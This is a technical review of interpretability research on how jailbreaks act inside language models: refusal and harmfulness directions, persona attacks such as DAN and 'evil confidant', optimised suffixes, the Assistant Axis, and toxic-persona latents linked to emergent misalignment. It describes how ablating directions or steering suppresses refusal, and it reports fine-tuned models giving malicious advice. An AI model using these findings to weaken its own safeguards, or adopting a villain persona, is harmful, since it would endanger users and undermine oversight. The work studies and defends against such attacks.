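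A prompt can also change the model's activation along these directions. The researchers optimised suffixes both to lower activation along the first of the independent directions and to produce an agreeable opening. The suffixes lowered that activation substantially and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, close to the rate from ablating the direction. They designed the suffixes to do this, so we can't infer that ordinary jailbreaks work the same way. But a jailbreak could in principle weaken refusal while activation along the usual refusal direction stays normal, and a researcher who tracked only that direction would wrongly conclude that the attack had not affected refusal.

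### How many directions can act as one control

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as missing information or a task they can't perform. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six categories concerned safety or policy, including hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Others covered incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake.

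In Gemma, directions from different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Directions computed from different samples of the same category had cosines of about 0.95 or more, so the differences between categories are much larger than sampling error.

Yet the directions had similar effects when Joad and colleagues added them. They tested 200 prompts, chosen so that each unedited model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. In Gemma, adding any of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to at least 92% for both kinds. The direction for incomplete questions had a weaker effect in the other models and hardly changed refusals in Qwen. Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses nearly every prompt, so weaker steering gives a better comparison. With weaker steering, they found that refusals of harmful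 and benign prompts still rose together whichever direction they used, although refusals reached the ceiling more slowly with the non-safety directions.

A small model of the geometry shows how this can happen. Suppose the direction for category $c$ has a part $s$ that all categories share and a part $u_c$ of its own:

$$r_c = s + u_c$$

If every part has length 1 and all the parts are at right angles to each other, the cosine between any two categories' directions is 0.5, in the middle of the typical range. But adding any of these directions increases $s$ by the same amount. If refusal in later layers depends on $s$, all 11 directions will work as one control.

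Even directions at right angles can share a component. Take $b_1 = (1, 1)$ and $b_2 = (1, -1)$, where the first number is the shared refusal part. Their cosine is 0, yet adding either one raises the refusal part by 1, as does any mixture with positive weights that sum to 1. The difference $b_1 - b_2 = (0, 2)$ has no refusal part. This is one reason a refusal cone might allow only positive mixtures.

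The same model also predicts the effects of ablation. Suppose a request in category $k$ produces the activation $s + u_k$. Ablating another category's direction removes only half of the shared part, which may leave enough for the language model to refuse. Averaging all 11 category directions makes their individual parts small but keeps the shared part at full strength. Ablating that average removes the shared part completely.

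Joad and colleagues observed roughly this pattern. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 81.1% of refusals of harmful prompts in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen. In Gemma, no single category's direction removed more than 14.1%. Some single-category directions removed more in the other models, up to 73.5% in Qwen.

The ablation results are less reliable than the steering results. Joad and colleagues write that ablating their general safety direction made safety refusals collapse, but in their measurements on a combined test set, it removed only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma and 14.1% in Llama 3 8B. Arditi and colleagues removed almost all refusals in Llama 3 8B with one direction. Differences between the test sets may explain part of this discrepancy, but the figures are hard to reconcile.

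To look for the shared part directly, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break an activation into a few features from a large dictionary. For each category, they picked the ten features that were active much more often before correct refusals than before correct answers. Steering with these features also increased refusals of both harmful and benign prompts, while random features had much weaker effects. Some features appeared across the categories, but others, such as those for legal disclaimers or for replies that the question makes no sense, appeared in only one or a few.

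The category-specific parts affect how the model refuses. When the researchers asked Gemma how to steal money while steering it with the direction for questions that treat it as a person, it replied that it was an AI without feelings or the ability to act in the world. With the direction for incomplete questions, it said that it didn't understand. The styles were less distinct in Llama and Qwen, which often used safety language instead.

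A refusal that emphasises being an AI also describes the Assistant, so some refusal directions may partly represent the Assistant's character. If so, a persona prompt that makes the model stop describing itself as an AI could lower the reading on such a direction without changing the part shared across refusals. Researchers would need to separate the two parts before treating the lower reading as evidence of refusal suppression.

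### Weakening refusal without a new character

If refusal can fall without any change of character, a persona attack might succeed partly because of instructions that happen to accompany the character. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) studied a possible case by comparing 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with open-ended versions of the same questions.

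Llama 3.1 8B refused about 10% of the time on the open-ended questions, and Qwen3 8B about 1%. Both almost never refused the multiple-choice versions. Llama chose the correct letter about as often on questions it usually refused in open-ended form as on questions it never refused, so it wasn't refusing because it lacked knowledge.

The multiple-choice prompt in the main experiment did give the model a slight role, as an exam assistant. To find out what caused the effect, Epifantsev and colleagues tested the parts of such prompts separately. One sentence told the model it was answering a multiple-choice question, and another told it to reply with only a letter, but neither assigned a character. On 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form and answered correctly in multiple-choice form, adding the letter instruction cut the probability that the response opened with a refusal from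 about 0.5 to 0.05. The sentence about multiple choice alone left it between 0.34 and 0.52. Three different wordings gave similar results, and it didn't matter whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message.

Part of this fall comes from how the researchers measured refusal. They looked at the first token, which is usually "I" in a refusal, and a model that obeys an instruction to output only a letter can't start with "I cannot". This is an example of the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described. Choosing one of four options also gives less help than explaining the answer.

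The internal readings give better evidence that the refusal signal weakened. In Llama, the cosine with the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12 on open-ended questions that the model usually refused, but only about 0.035 to 0.038 on the multiple-choice versions and about 0.03 on benign prompts. The open-ended and multiple-choice versions differ in their whole format, including the options, so the comparison doesn't show that the letter instruction alone lowered the signal. In Qwen, the difference was small and noisy, and Epifantsev and colleagues treat it only as suggestive.

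Another experiment tested whether choosing a letter competes with refusing. In Llama, disabling the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters raised the probability of opening with a refusal from just under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. This suggests some competition between answering and refusing, but the increase recovers only a small part of the refusal seen without the letter instruction. In Qwen, refusal didn't return.

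An ordinary formatting instruction can therefore sharply reduce refusal in Llama without introducing a new character. Telling the model to reply with a letter had a much larger effect than telling it that it was answering a multiple-choice question. This makes one possible persona-shift explanation less likely, namely that the format makes the model act like an exam candidate.

### What the direction can tell us about a jailbreak

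Adding the refusal direction is enough to make these models refuse harmless requests, and ablating it usually stops them from refusing harmful ones, with exceptions such as Llama 2 under its default system prompt. These results don't show that every jailbreak works by acting on this direction.

If activation along the refusal direction stayed normal during a persona attack, that would be consistent with blocking or bypass. But the attack might also have lowered activation along one of the independent refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. To rule that out, a researcher would have to measure several refusal directions during the attack and restore them together.

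## Does a jailbroken model still register that a request is harmful?

A jailbreak could work by preventing the model's activations from representing the request as harmful, or the model could represent the harm and comply anyway. Measuring the refusal direction can't distinguish these cases, because that direction could represent harm as well as refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by studying cases where a model's behaviour doesn't match the harmfulness of the request. They concluded that some jailbreaks weaken refusal while leaving the representation of harm largely in place.

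### Separating harmfulness from refusal

The study relied on exceptional cases in which Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B answered harmful requests without any jailbreak or refused harmless ones because of a misleading word. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company.

At each token position, Zhao and colleagues first found the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored each exception by which of the two averages it resembled more:

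$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

Here $h$ is the activation for the exception and each $\mu$ is an average. If activations at a position track harm, a harmful request that the model answered should score above zero, and a harmless request that it refused should score below zero. If they track refusal, the signs should be reversed.

At the request position, the average scores tracked whether the request was harmful. At the assistant-start position, they tracked whether the model refused, although in Llama 2 this pattern appeared only in later layers. The researchers also tested neighbouring tokens. The last token of the request was the only position where harmful requests that the model accepted scored as harmful, and harmless requests that it refused scored as harmless, in all three models.

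The harmless exceptions are more convincing evidence than the harmful ones. They come from a dataset built around alarming words such as "kill", yet their activations at the request position fell on the harmless side. For the harmful exceptions, the researchers seem to have used different requests at the two positions. At the request position, they could count a request as answered if the model answered it without the template tokens, even if it normally refused. Many of these are therefore ordinary harmful requests, so we would expect them to resemble other harmful requests whatever the position tracks.

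Zhao and colleagues then used difference-in-means to compute a harmfulness direction at the request position and a refusal direction at the assistant-start position. Adding either direction made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

In Llama 2, the average cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1. For comparison, activations for refused requests had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those for answered requests had −0.14. But directions with a small cosine can still have the same effect, as several refusal directions in other studies do. Since both directions can produce refusals, the harmfulness direction might just be a weaker way to control refusal. Ruling this out required a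 task in which detecting harm and refusing lead to opposite answers.

### The reply-inversion task

In the reply-inversion task, the model sees a request followed by a question about whether it could cause harm. It must reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so recognising harm should produce an agreeable word, while a tendency to refuse should produce "No". The table shows the usual results when the researchers steered Qwen2.

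| Request | Change to the activations | Usual reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | "No" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract the refusal direction | "Certainly" |

Adding the harmfulness direction moves the reply away from "No" and makes the model refuse ordinary requests. The simplest explanation for both effects is that the direction changes how harmful the model represents the request to be, and the model then gives whichever reply fits the task. A weaker refusal direction would have kept the reply at "No", and a general push towards agreeing would not have produced refusals. This evidence is causal because the researchers changed one direction at a time and saw different effects, whereas the clustering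 shows only what the activations correlate with.

Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question but the refusal direction to every token, including the template, which complicates the comparison. Adding the refusal direction right before the answer could produce "No" even if it also made the request seem more harmful. But when they first added the refusal direction to the request tokens alone, it had almost no effect on the replies to harmful requests, which makes a hidden effect on perceived harm less likely.

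The results were similar with other wordings of the question and in the other models, though the researchers had to choose wordings for each model because small models sometimes answered the request instead of the question. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) uses the same task to sort attention heads. If scaling a head's output changes the model's judgement of harm, the head contributes to recognising harm, not just to refusing.

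The task also showed that the harmfulness direction varies by category of harm. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, while the corresponding refusal directions averaged 0.89. For requests in this category, subtracting its own harmfulness direction changed the reply to "No" every time. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so 32% of the time, and subtracting the average over all categories did so 52% of the time. Measuring harmfulness along an averaged direction could therefore miss harm that the model represents clearly.

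### What different jailbreaks do to each reading

Zhao and colleagues studied jailbreaks by averaging these similarity scores over all layers, which gave each prompt a harmfulness score at the request position and a refusal score at the assistant-start position. Optimised suffixes and adversarial templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, while the harmfulness score often stayed high. Persuasion sometimes pushed the harmfulness score below zero. That drop may be partly accurate, because persuasion rewrites the request, for example as an exercise in defending against an attack, and the new version may be less plainly harmful.

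They also used the harmfulness reading to build a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a prompt as harmful if the reading is above zero. For each model, the table gives the share of unrefused harmful prompts that Latent Guard detected.

| Prompts that got past refusal | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 100.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial template | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |
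| Persuasion | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Harmful request with no jailbreak | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

For nearly half of the successful template attacks on Qwen2, the reading was on the harmless side, which limits the claim that templates leave harm recognition intact. The harm was still detectable from the text, since Llama Guard 3, a separate model Meta trained to classify unsafe content, flagged 91.4% of the same prompts.

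But a low detection rate could also mean that Latent Guard is a poor detector for Qwen2. It detected 54.6% of the harmful requests that Qwen2 answered without any jailbreak, about the same share as for templates. Its accuracy also depends on the examples used to compute the averages. On a separate set of hateful texts, its detection rate for Qwen2 rose from 39.5% to 91.9% after the researchers added a few similar examples. So the templates may have weakened Qwen2's representation of harm, or Latent Guard may have missed a representation that was still there.

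The 100% figures for the Llama models are also open to doubt because the test didn't include harmless requests inside the same templates. A template that describes an immoral character could raise the harmfulness reading for any request, even a request for a soup recipe. Chowdhury and colleagues made this comparison with their own role-play prompts and found that the contrast between harmful and harmless requests stays strong at the request but weakens at the assistant-start position.

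Zhao and colleagues don't say how many of their templates assign a character. The one template they print does, but they report results only for all the templates combined, so we can't calculate a separate rate for persona attacks.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures a persona attack, DAN, separately from two other kinds of jailbreak. PAIR uses a second model to keep rewriting a request until it works, and CodeAttack disguises the request as a programming task. In Llama 3.1 8B, successful DAN prompts kept the harmfulness reading high but lowered the refusal reading. CodeAttack lowered both. With PAIR, the harmfulness reading was lower than for benign prompts, but the refusal reading was active.

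The refusal-suppression account predicts the DAN result in Llama, though a new persona that prevented refusal would produce the same result. The PAIR result is harder to explain by refusal suppression. It suggests that a model can comply with a request even when a refusal signal is present, perhaps because it represents the rewritten request as harmless.

The pattern for DAN was less clear in Qwen 2.5 7B. DAN prompts had moderate to high readings on both directions and lay closer to ordinary harmful requests than PAIR prompts did. If the refusal signal was near normal, DAN must have worked through blocking or bypass in that model. But Chua and colleagues found that Qwen's refusal readings across layers were weaker than Llama's for all the attacks, so it is hard to say what counts as normal.

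Chua and colleagues also took readings while the models were answering. The harmfulness reading was high during answers to DAN and PAIR prompts, and moderate during answers to CodeAttack. They conclude that a model recognises harmful content as it writes it, even if it didn't recognise the request as harmful. This evidence is weaker than the readings from before the answer, because a high reading may just reflect the text the model has already written. They also took each group's reading at its peak token, which makes the readings look stronger than an average would.

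### Harmfulness or refusal near the answer?

An earlier paper, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024), reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that jailbreaks reduce a model's perception of harm. Ball et al. tested 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful questions on four chat models. To find a "harmfulness vector", they had ChatGPT turn each harmful question into a harmless one with mostly the same words, then subtracted the average activations on the harmless questions from those on the harmful ones. They drew their conclusion because most of the effective jailbreaks lowered activation along this vector.

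Ball and colleagues measured harmfulness at the tag that closes the user's turn, one of the template tokens after the request. According to Zhao and colleagues, these tokens mainly encode refusal. If so, jailbreak prompts may look like harmless prompts there because the model is about to answer both, and the lower harmfulness score may reflect weaker refusal.

Ball and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the analysis with a vector averaged over all the tokens of the question. The jailbreaks still lowered the reading, but by less in every model except MPT 7B. We would expect a smaller drop if the first vector had partly measured refusal, although averaging over many irrelevant tokens could also have reduced the drop.

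Adding the original vector to the activations for harmless questions made models refuse. But both of Zhao and colleagues' directions can do that too, so this result doesn't show which one the vector resembles. A better test would be to add the vector during the reply-inversion task and see whether the model answers "Certainly".

The persona jailbreak "evil confidant", which assigns the model a malicious character, succeeded 96.88% of the time on Qwen1.5 14B, yet it lowered the harmfulness reading less than other jailbreaks did. That success rate is probably too high, because the researchers used whichever of two automatic judges gave the higher score. Hiding the question among requests for poems produced one of the largest drops in the reading but succeeded only 29.83% of the time on the same model.

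If the vector measures harmfulness, the evil confidant attack worked without doing much to hide the harm, which is consistent with both explanations. If it measures refusal, the attack worked without weakening refusal very much. That would favour the persona-shift explanation, in which the new character blocks or bypasses refusal.

Another experiment by Ball and colleagues gives more support to the refusal suppression explanation. For each type of jailbreak, they computed the average change it made to the activation at that tag, then subtracted this vector while the model answered other successful jailbreaks. Vectors from different types mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and subtracting each type's vector stopped most attacks of other types.

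The vector from optimised suffixes is the most informative because suffixes don't assign a character. In both Vicuna models and in Qwen, subtracting it stopped all 20 evil confidant attacks tested, while subtracting a random vector of the same length left 60% to 100% of them working. Persona attacks and suffixes may therefore share an effect, and weaker refusal is an obvious candidate. But subtracting the suffix vector could also push refusal far above its normal level, which might stop even an attack that hadn't lowered refusal.

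Some researchers still use the refusal direction to measure harm. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks, projects activations onto the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues and calls the result a harmfulness score. A detector based on such a score can work well even though the score is misnamed, since harm and refusal usually go together. But the name is misleading when researchers use the score to explain an attack, because a low score could mean either that the model didn't register the harm or that it did but didn't prepare to refuse.

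The distinction between harmfulness and refusal also looks less clear once the model has begun to answer. In a study of prefill attacks, Kwon derived a direction by comparing cases where a small Qwen model refused with cases where it complied. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction (absolute cosine 0.06). If harmfulness and refusal were controlled separately, adding this direction should have restored refusal, but under a strong attack it restored at most 7% of refusals. Adding the harmfulness direction did restore refusal, but it also made the model refuse harmless requests.

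Kwon suggests that the decision to refuse is spread over several directions. A classifier that used the whole activation distinguished refusals from compliance with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best single direction reached 0.727. He had only 70 examples for this comparison, and he studied answers that an attacker had already forced to start agreeably. His result is compatible with what Zhao and colleagues found before the answer starts, but it means that their two directions may not describe the whole process. They present their work as an existence proof in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and acknowledge that harmfulness and refusal could be encoded in other ways.

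### Training a model to connect the two

If some jailbreaks work because recognising harm no longer leads to refusal, strengthening that connection should make them fail. Chua and colleagues designed their HARC training method to do this. On a harmful prompt, they measure the activation's cosine with the harmfulness direction at the request position, $p_{\text{harm}}$, and its cosine with the refusal direction just after the request, $p_{\text{ref}}$. Training then reduces the penalty

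$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

with $m = 0.5$, so the penalty disappears only when both cosines reach 0.5. Suppose a prompt gives $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.5$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$. The first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training raises only the refusal reading. On harmless prompts, a separate penalty pushes both readings down to zero or below. The method applies similar penalties during the answer, trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests, and discourages changes to its answers on harmless ones.

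The researchers scored answers to four kinds of attack for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Training reduced the average score from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The trained models also refused fewer of the harmless requests in a standard test than before, so the reduction didn't come from refusing everything. Scores for CodeAttack fell least, from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama. This fits the attack's low readings on both directions, because training has little to connect to refusal when the model barely recognizes the harm.

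Training on refusals accounts for some of the improvement. On three of the attacks, the same training without the penalties on the two directions gave an average of 0.233 in Llama and 0.400 in Qwen, compared with 0.120 and 0.173 for the full method. The penalties therefore helped, but that doesn't prove they improved the connection between harm and refusal. The formula rewards two high readings separately, without requiring one to cause the other, so the training could have strengthened refusal without strengthening that connection.

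The method's effect on persona attacks is also unclear. After training, the readings for DAN prompts moved towards those for ordinary harmful requests in both models, but Chua and colleagues didn't include DAN in their tests of attack success. The closest attack they tested was DeepInception, which places the request inside nested fictional scenes. Its score fell to 0.010 in both models, but training on refusals alone had already reduced it to 0.090.

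### A character who knows and doesn't care

If a model complies while still representing the request as harmful, the jailbreak can't have worked by disguising the request. Retained harm recognition mainly establishes this, and it is compatible with both accounts. In the refusal-suppression account, the model recognises the harm, but the attack weakens the signal that would normally make it refuse. In the persona-shift account, the model speaks as a character who knows the request is harmful and doesn't care.

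To write convincingly as someone who wants to hurt people, the model may need to represent which answers would hurt them. A high harmfulness reading during an "evil confidant" attack would then be part of playing the character well, not a sign that the Assistant is still present but unable to refuse.

Even without a jailbreak prompt, models can comply with requests they recognise as harmful. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of answers to harmful requests. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but their harmfulness readings for those requests barely changed. This could reflect a loss of refusal alone, but it is also compatible with a change in persona. Under the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, the training would be evidence about what the Assistant is like, and an Assistant who has become willing to help with crimes could still recognise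 them as crimes.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a more literal case of two characters in one model. The researchers trained a model to have a second, "honest" persona that reviews the main model's answers. In 30 attempts to jailbreak the main model, using DAN and other techniques, the honest persona never approved a harmful answer. An automated tool that targeted the honest persona directly got it to approve one after four attempts on average. So a single network can produce harmful text as one character and flag it as another. But the honest persona judges an answer that already exists, so this doesn't show that the main persona represented the harm while writing it.

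Researchers could learn more by having a model respond to the same harmful request, under similar instructions, once as a criminal who understands the harm and once as a naive character who doesn't. If the harmfulness reading stays the same, the model probably represents harm independently of the character. If it is lower for the naive character, the reading depends partly on persona, and a high reading when the model plays a villain would not show that the Assistant's own recognition of harm had survived.

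## Does a persona attack change the model's character?

A model that has taken on a villain's character should differ from the default Assistant in more than its willingness to help with a crime. To find those differences, researchers need a measure of character that doesn't depend on whether the model refuses. Lu and colleagues built one, the Assistant Axis, and checked whether it predicts harmful answers. Others have looked for internal features that represent particular personas, such as a malicious one.

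### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With another model's help, they drew up 275 roles, such as lawyer, gamer, oracle and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Under every prompt, each model answered 240 questions meant to bring out differences in character, such as one about its view of people who take credit for others' work. A judge model then sorted the answers by whether the answering model fully played the role, played it while still calling itself an AI, or didn't play it at all.

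For each role, the researchers averaged the residual stream in a middle layer over all the tokens of the answers that played the role, and called this average a role vector. They averaged full and partial role-play separately, so one role could yield two vectors. Each model had between 377 and 463 role vectors.

They then used principal component analysis to find the main ways the roles differ. This method finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles, which is few for a space with thousands of dimensions.

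The first direction ordered the roles almost identically in all three models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was only 3% of the range from the consultants' end. On the other leading directions, it was at least 27% of the range from either end. In these models' representations, characters therefore seem to differ most in how much they resemble the Assistant.

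The Assistant Axis itself comes from a simpler calculation:

$$a = \mu_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i$$

Here $\mu_{\text{Assistant}}$ is the average activation when the model answers the same questions as itself, and $v_1, \dots, v_N$ are the vectors for the fully played roles. In the middle layer, the axis had a cosine above 0.71 with the first principal component. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction for other models because a model's first component may not concern the Assistant.

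The questions were chosen to reveal character rather than provoke refusals, so the axis shouldn't just be the refusal direction. The two could still overlap, because the Assistant may answer a personal question by explaining that an AI has no views of its own. Joad and colleagues found that the direction for this kind of refusal can also make models refuse harmful requests.

The axis may also partly measure style. A ghost's answers read very differently from a consultant's, and the researchers took their averages over the words of those answers. When they ran the same answers through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which was not trained as an Assistant, they got nearly identical components. They conclude that models inherit these dimensions from pre-training, but the result would also follow if the components described differences in the text, which any capable model would represent when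 reading it.

### Distance from the Assistant and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues tested persona attacks on the same three models, using 1,100 combinations of a persona prompt and a harmful question sampled from Shah and colleagues' dataset. The attacks succeeded in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, depending on the model. Without the persona prompts, the models gave harmful answers in 0.5% to 4.5% of cases. The judge model agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 answers.

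The comparison removed the whole persona prompt, so the difference in success rates includes the effect of any instructions or justifications that came with the character. The success rates alone therefore can't show that position on the axis matters, but steering the models towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers, which suggests that it does.

In the first turn of a two-turn experiment, the model received one of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question, and the researchers measured its position on the Assistant Axis. In the second turn, they asked a harmful question. They created 2,750 openings and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The farther an opening had moved the model from the Assistant, the more often the model gave harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

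The reading can't just reflect harmful text, because it came from an answer to an unrelated question, before the model saw the harmful one. But the role prompt remained in the conversation, so it could have caused both the position on the axis and the harmful answer. A prompt that tells the model to play a demon might move it away from the Assistant and separately make harmful answers seem appropriate. To test whether the position itself causes harmful answers, a researcher would have to keep the role the same and change only the position.

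The correlations are also moderate. A straight-line relationship with the axis accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmfulness between openings. The axis does not capture the difference between the angel and demon roles, for example, which lay at a similar distance from the Assistant even though the demon gave harmful answers more often.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first coordinate measures resemblance to the Assistant and the second measures malice. The Assistant is at $(0, 0)$, the angel at $(-3, -2)$ and the demon at $(-3, 2)$. The angel and the demon both have a projection of $-3$ on the Assistant Axis, so that measurement can't distinguish them, although the demon is much more malicious.

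Roles near the Assistant's end very rarely led to harmful answers, while roles far from it went with either safe or harmful behaviour, depending on the character. Lu and colleagues interpret this to mean that leaving the Assistant persona makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable.

The angel result is a problem for the simplest persona-shift account, in which refusal belongs to the Assistant and disappears when the model plays another character. In a better version, the model complies when its new character would, which also explains why Shah and colleagues found that an attack's success depends on the choice of character. But the refusal-suppression account can explain the same difference if a demon prompt weakens the refusal signal more than an angel prompt does, which the two-turn experiment didn't measure.

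The wording of the questions may have exaggerated the difference between characters. One question is about the strategies "you" use to make a ransomware attack succeed. A demon can stay in character while accepting the premise that it carries out such attacks, but an angel can reject that premise. The difference might be smaller for requests that don't assume the character is a criminal.

We also don't know whether the model was still at the same position on the axis when it received the harmful question. In longer conversations without assigned roles, Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message strongly predicted the model's position in its next answer, but only weakly predicted the change from its previous answer. A harmful question could therefore have moved the model again, towards the Assistant or further away.

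### The toxic-persona latent

Since distance from the Assistant doesn't reveal which character the model has adopted, some researchers have searched for more specific features with sparse autoencoders, the method Joad and colleagues used to study refusal. Such a network approximates an activation $x$ by a sum:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is a direction in the network's dictionary and $z_i$ is how strongly that direction is present. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and almost all the $z_i$ are zero for any one token. To work out what a latent represents, researchers read the texts on which it is most active and add its direction to the model's activations to see how the answers change.

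*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used a dictionary of about 2.1 million latents for GPT-4o to study emergent misalignment. This is when training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. Wang and colleagues found that training on wrong advice has the same effect. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who wanted ideas for making money quickly.

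They compared the model's latents before and after such training on 44 questions that might elicit misaligned answers. Among the 1,000 latents whose activity had increased most, they used steering to find the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective one was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text, so they named it the "toxic persona" latent.

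Adding this latent's direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In the main set of fine-tuned models, the latent's average activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

Wang and colleagues tested whether jailbreak prompts activate the same latent by measuring its activity on 15,000 jailbreak prompts collected online and 15,000 ordinary instructions. Another model labelled the prompts that described a transgressive persona in detail. The latent's peak activity was higher for a randomly chosen persona jailbreak than for a randomly chosen ordinary instruction 96% of the time. When the comparison was with one of the other jailbreaks, it was higher 93% of the time.

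This is good evidence that persona jailbreaks differ internally from other jailbreaks, but it concerns the text of the prompts, not whether they worked. A latent that is active on villains' quotations should be active on a detailed description of a villain, whether or not the model goes on to speak as one. The latent was also highly active on passages users flagged as offensive, which needn't assign the model any role. Its peak activation can also come from a single lurid phrase.

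A fairer test would compare a prompt that tells the model to play a villain with one that asks it to summarise a story about the same villain. If the latent is equally active just before both answers, it represents the villain's presence in the text. If it is much more active when the model has to speak as the villain, that would be better evidence of a change in character. Researchers could then subtract the latent during the attack to see whether the model stopped complying. Wang and colleagues ran their subtraction experiments on fine-tuned models.

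Their results for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, are harder to explain by the content of the prompt. They used reinforcement learning to reward versions of OpenAI's o3-mini for giving incorrect advice. In their reasoning, these models referred to alternative personas much more often than models rewarded for correct advice. The personas they described themselves as included "DAN" and "AntiGPT", which come from well-known jailbreaks. This links the characters to bad behaviour, although it doesn't show that a prompt naming such a character works through the same internal change.

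### Turning up a jailbreak persona in open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. One feature in Gemma 3 27B activates on attempts to put the Assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. The model gave misaligned answers 62.08% of the time when steered with this feature, compared with at most 35.00% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. The steered model called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, though it sometimes added that they were hypothetical.

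The questions called for things like opinions and ideas, so the model could answer them maliciously without overcoming a refusal. The experiment shows that a feature connected with persona jailbreaks can change the model's character more generally, but not that a real jailbreak activates the feature strongly enough to do so.

The 62.08% figure also depends on the choice of questions. Vetter and colleagues used the eight questions that Betley and colleagues featured most prominently. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues chose these questions after seeing the results, and that the misalignment rate was 20% on these questions but 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. Comparing the steered and fine-tuned models is still informative because they answered the same eight questions, but we can't infer from either percentage how the model would behave in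 ordinary use.

Steering with a random feature rarely had this effect. In the three smaller models, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 random features that had also changed during fine-tuning. On average, these produced misaligned answers in at most 0.20% of cases, compared with 2.22% to 4.63% for features selected by meaning. The low averages for the selected features also show that many of them did nothing, though their descriptions sounded relevant.

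Across the four models, the increase in a feature's activity during fine-tuning did not predict how much misalignment the feature caused when steered. So the persona feature that is most active during a jailbreak may not be its cause. A feature could be very active because the prompt contains a lot of text about villains, while a less active feature has more effect on the answer.

Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned models on web documents, many about villains and domination, that strongly activated these features. Training made the feature more active in 21 of 23 cases. But training on the human-written documents didn't reliably make the models misaligned, even when the researchers reformatted the documents as answers to questions, and the outputs often became incoherent. The researchers also had a model write new question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents. Training on those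 pairs raised misalignment to as much as 10.83%, and the answers stayed mostly coherent.

Exposure to villains and more activity in a villain-related feature were therefore not enough to turn the Assistant into a villain. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the question-and-answer pairs may connect a character from pre-training to the Assistant's role. A persona attack might make a similar connection within one prompt by telling the model to answer as the villain. But the new pairs also contained model-written prose, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the format or the prose mattered more.

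Strengthening features that represent the Assistant can reduce misalignment. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for statements about being an assistant cut misalignment from 22.92% to 1.67%. This fits the view that the Assistant's character normally restrains malicious behaviour, at least in fine-tuned models.

### Questions with nothing to refuse

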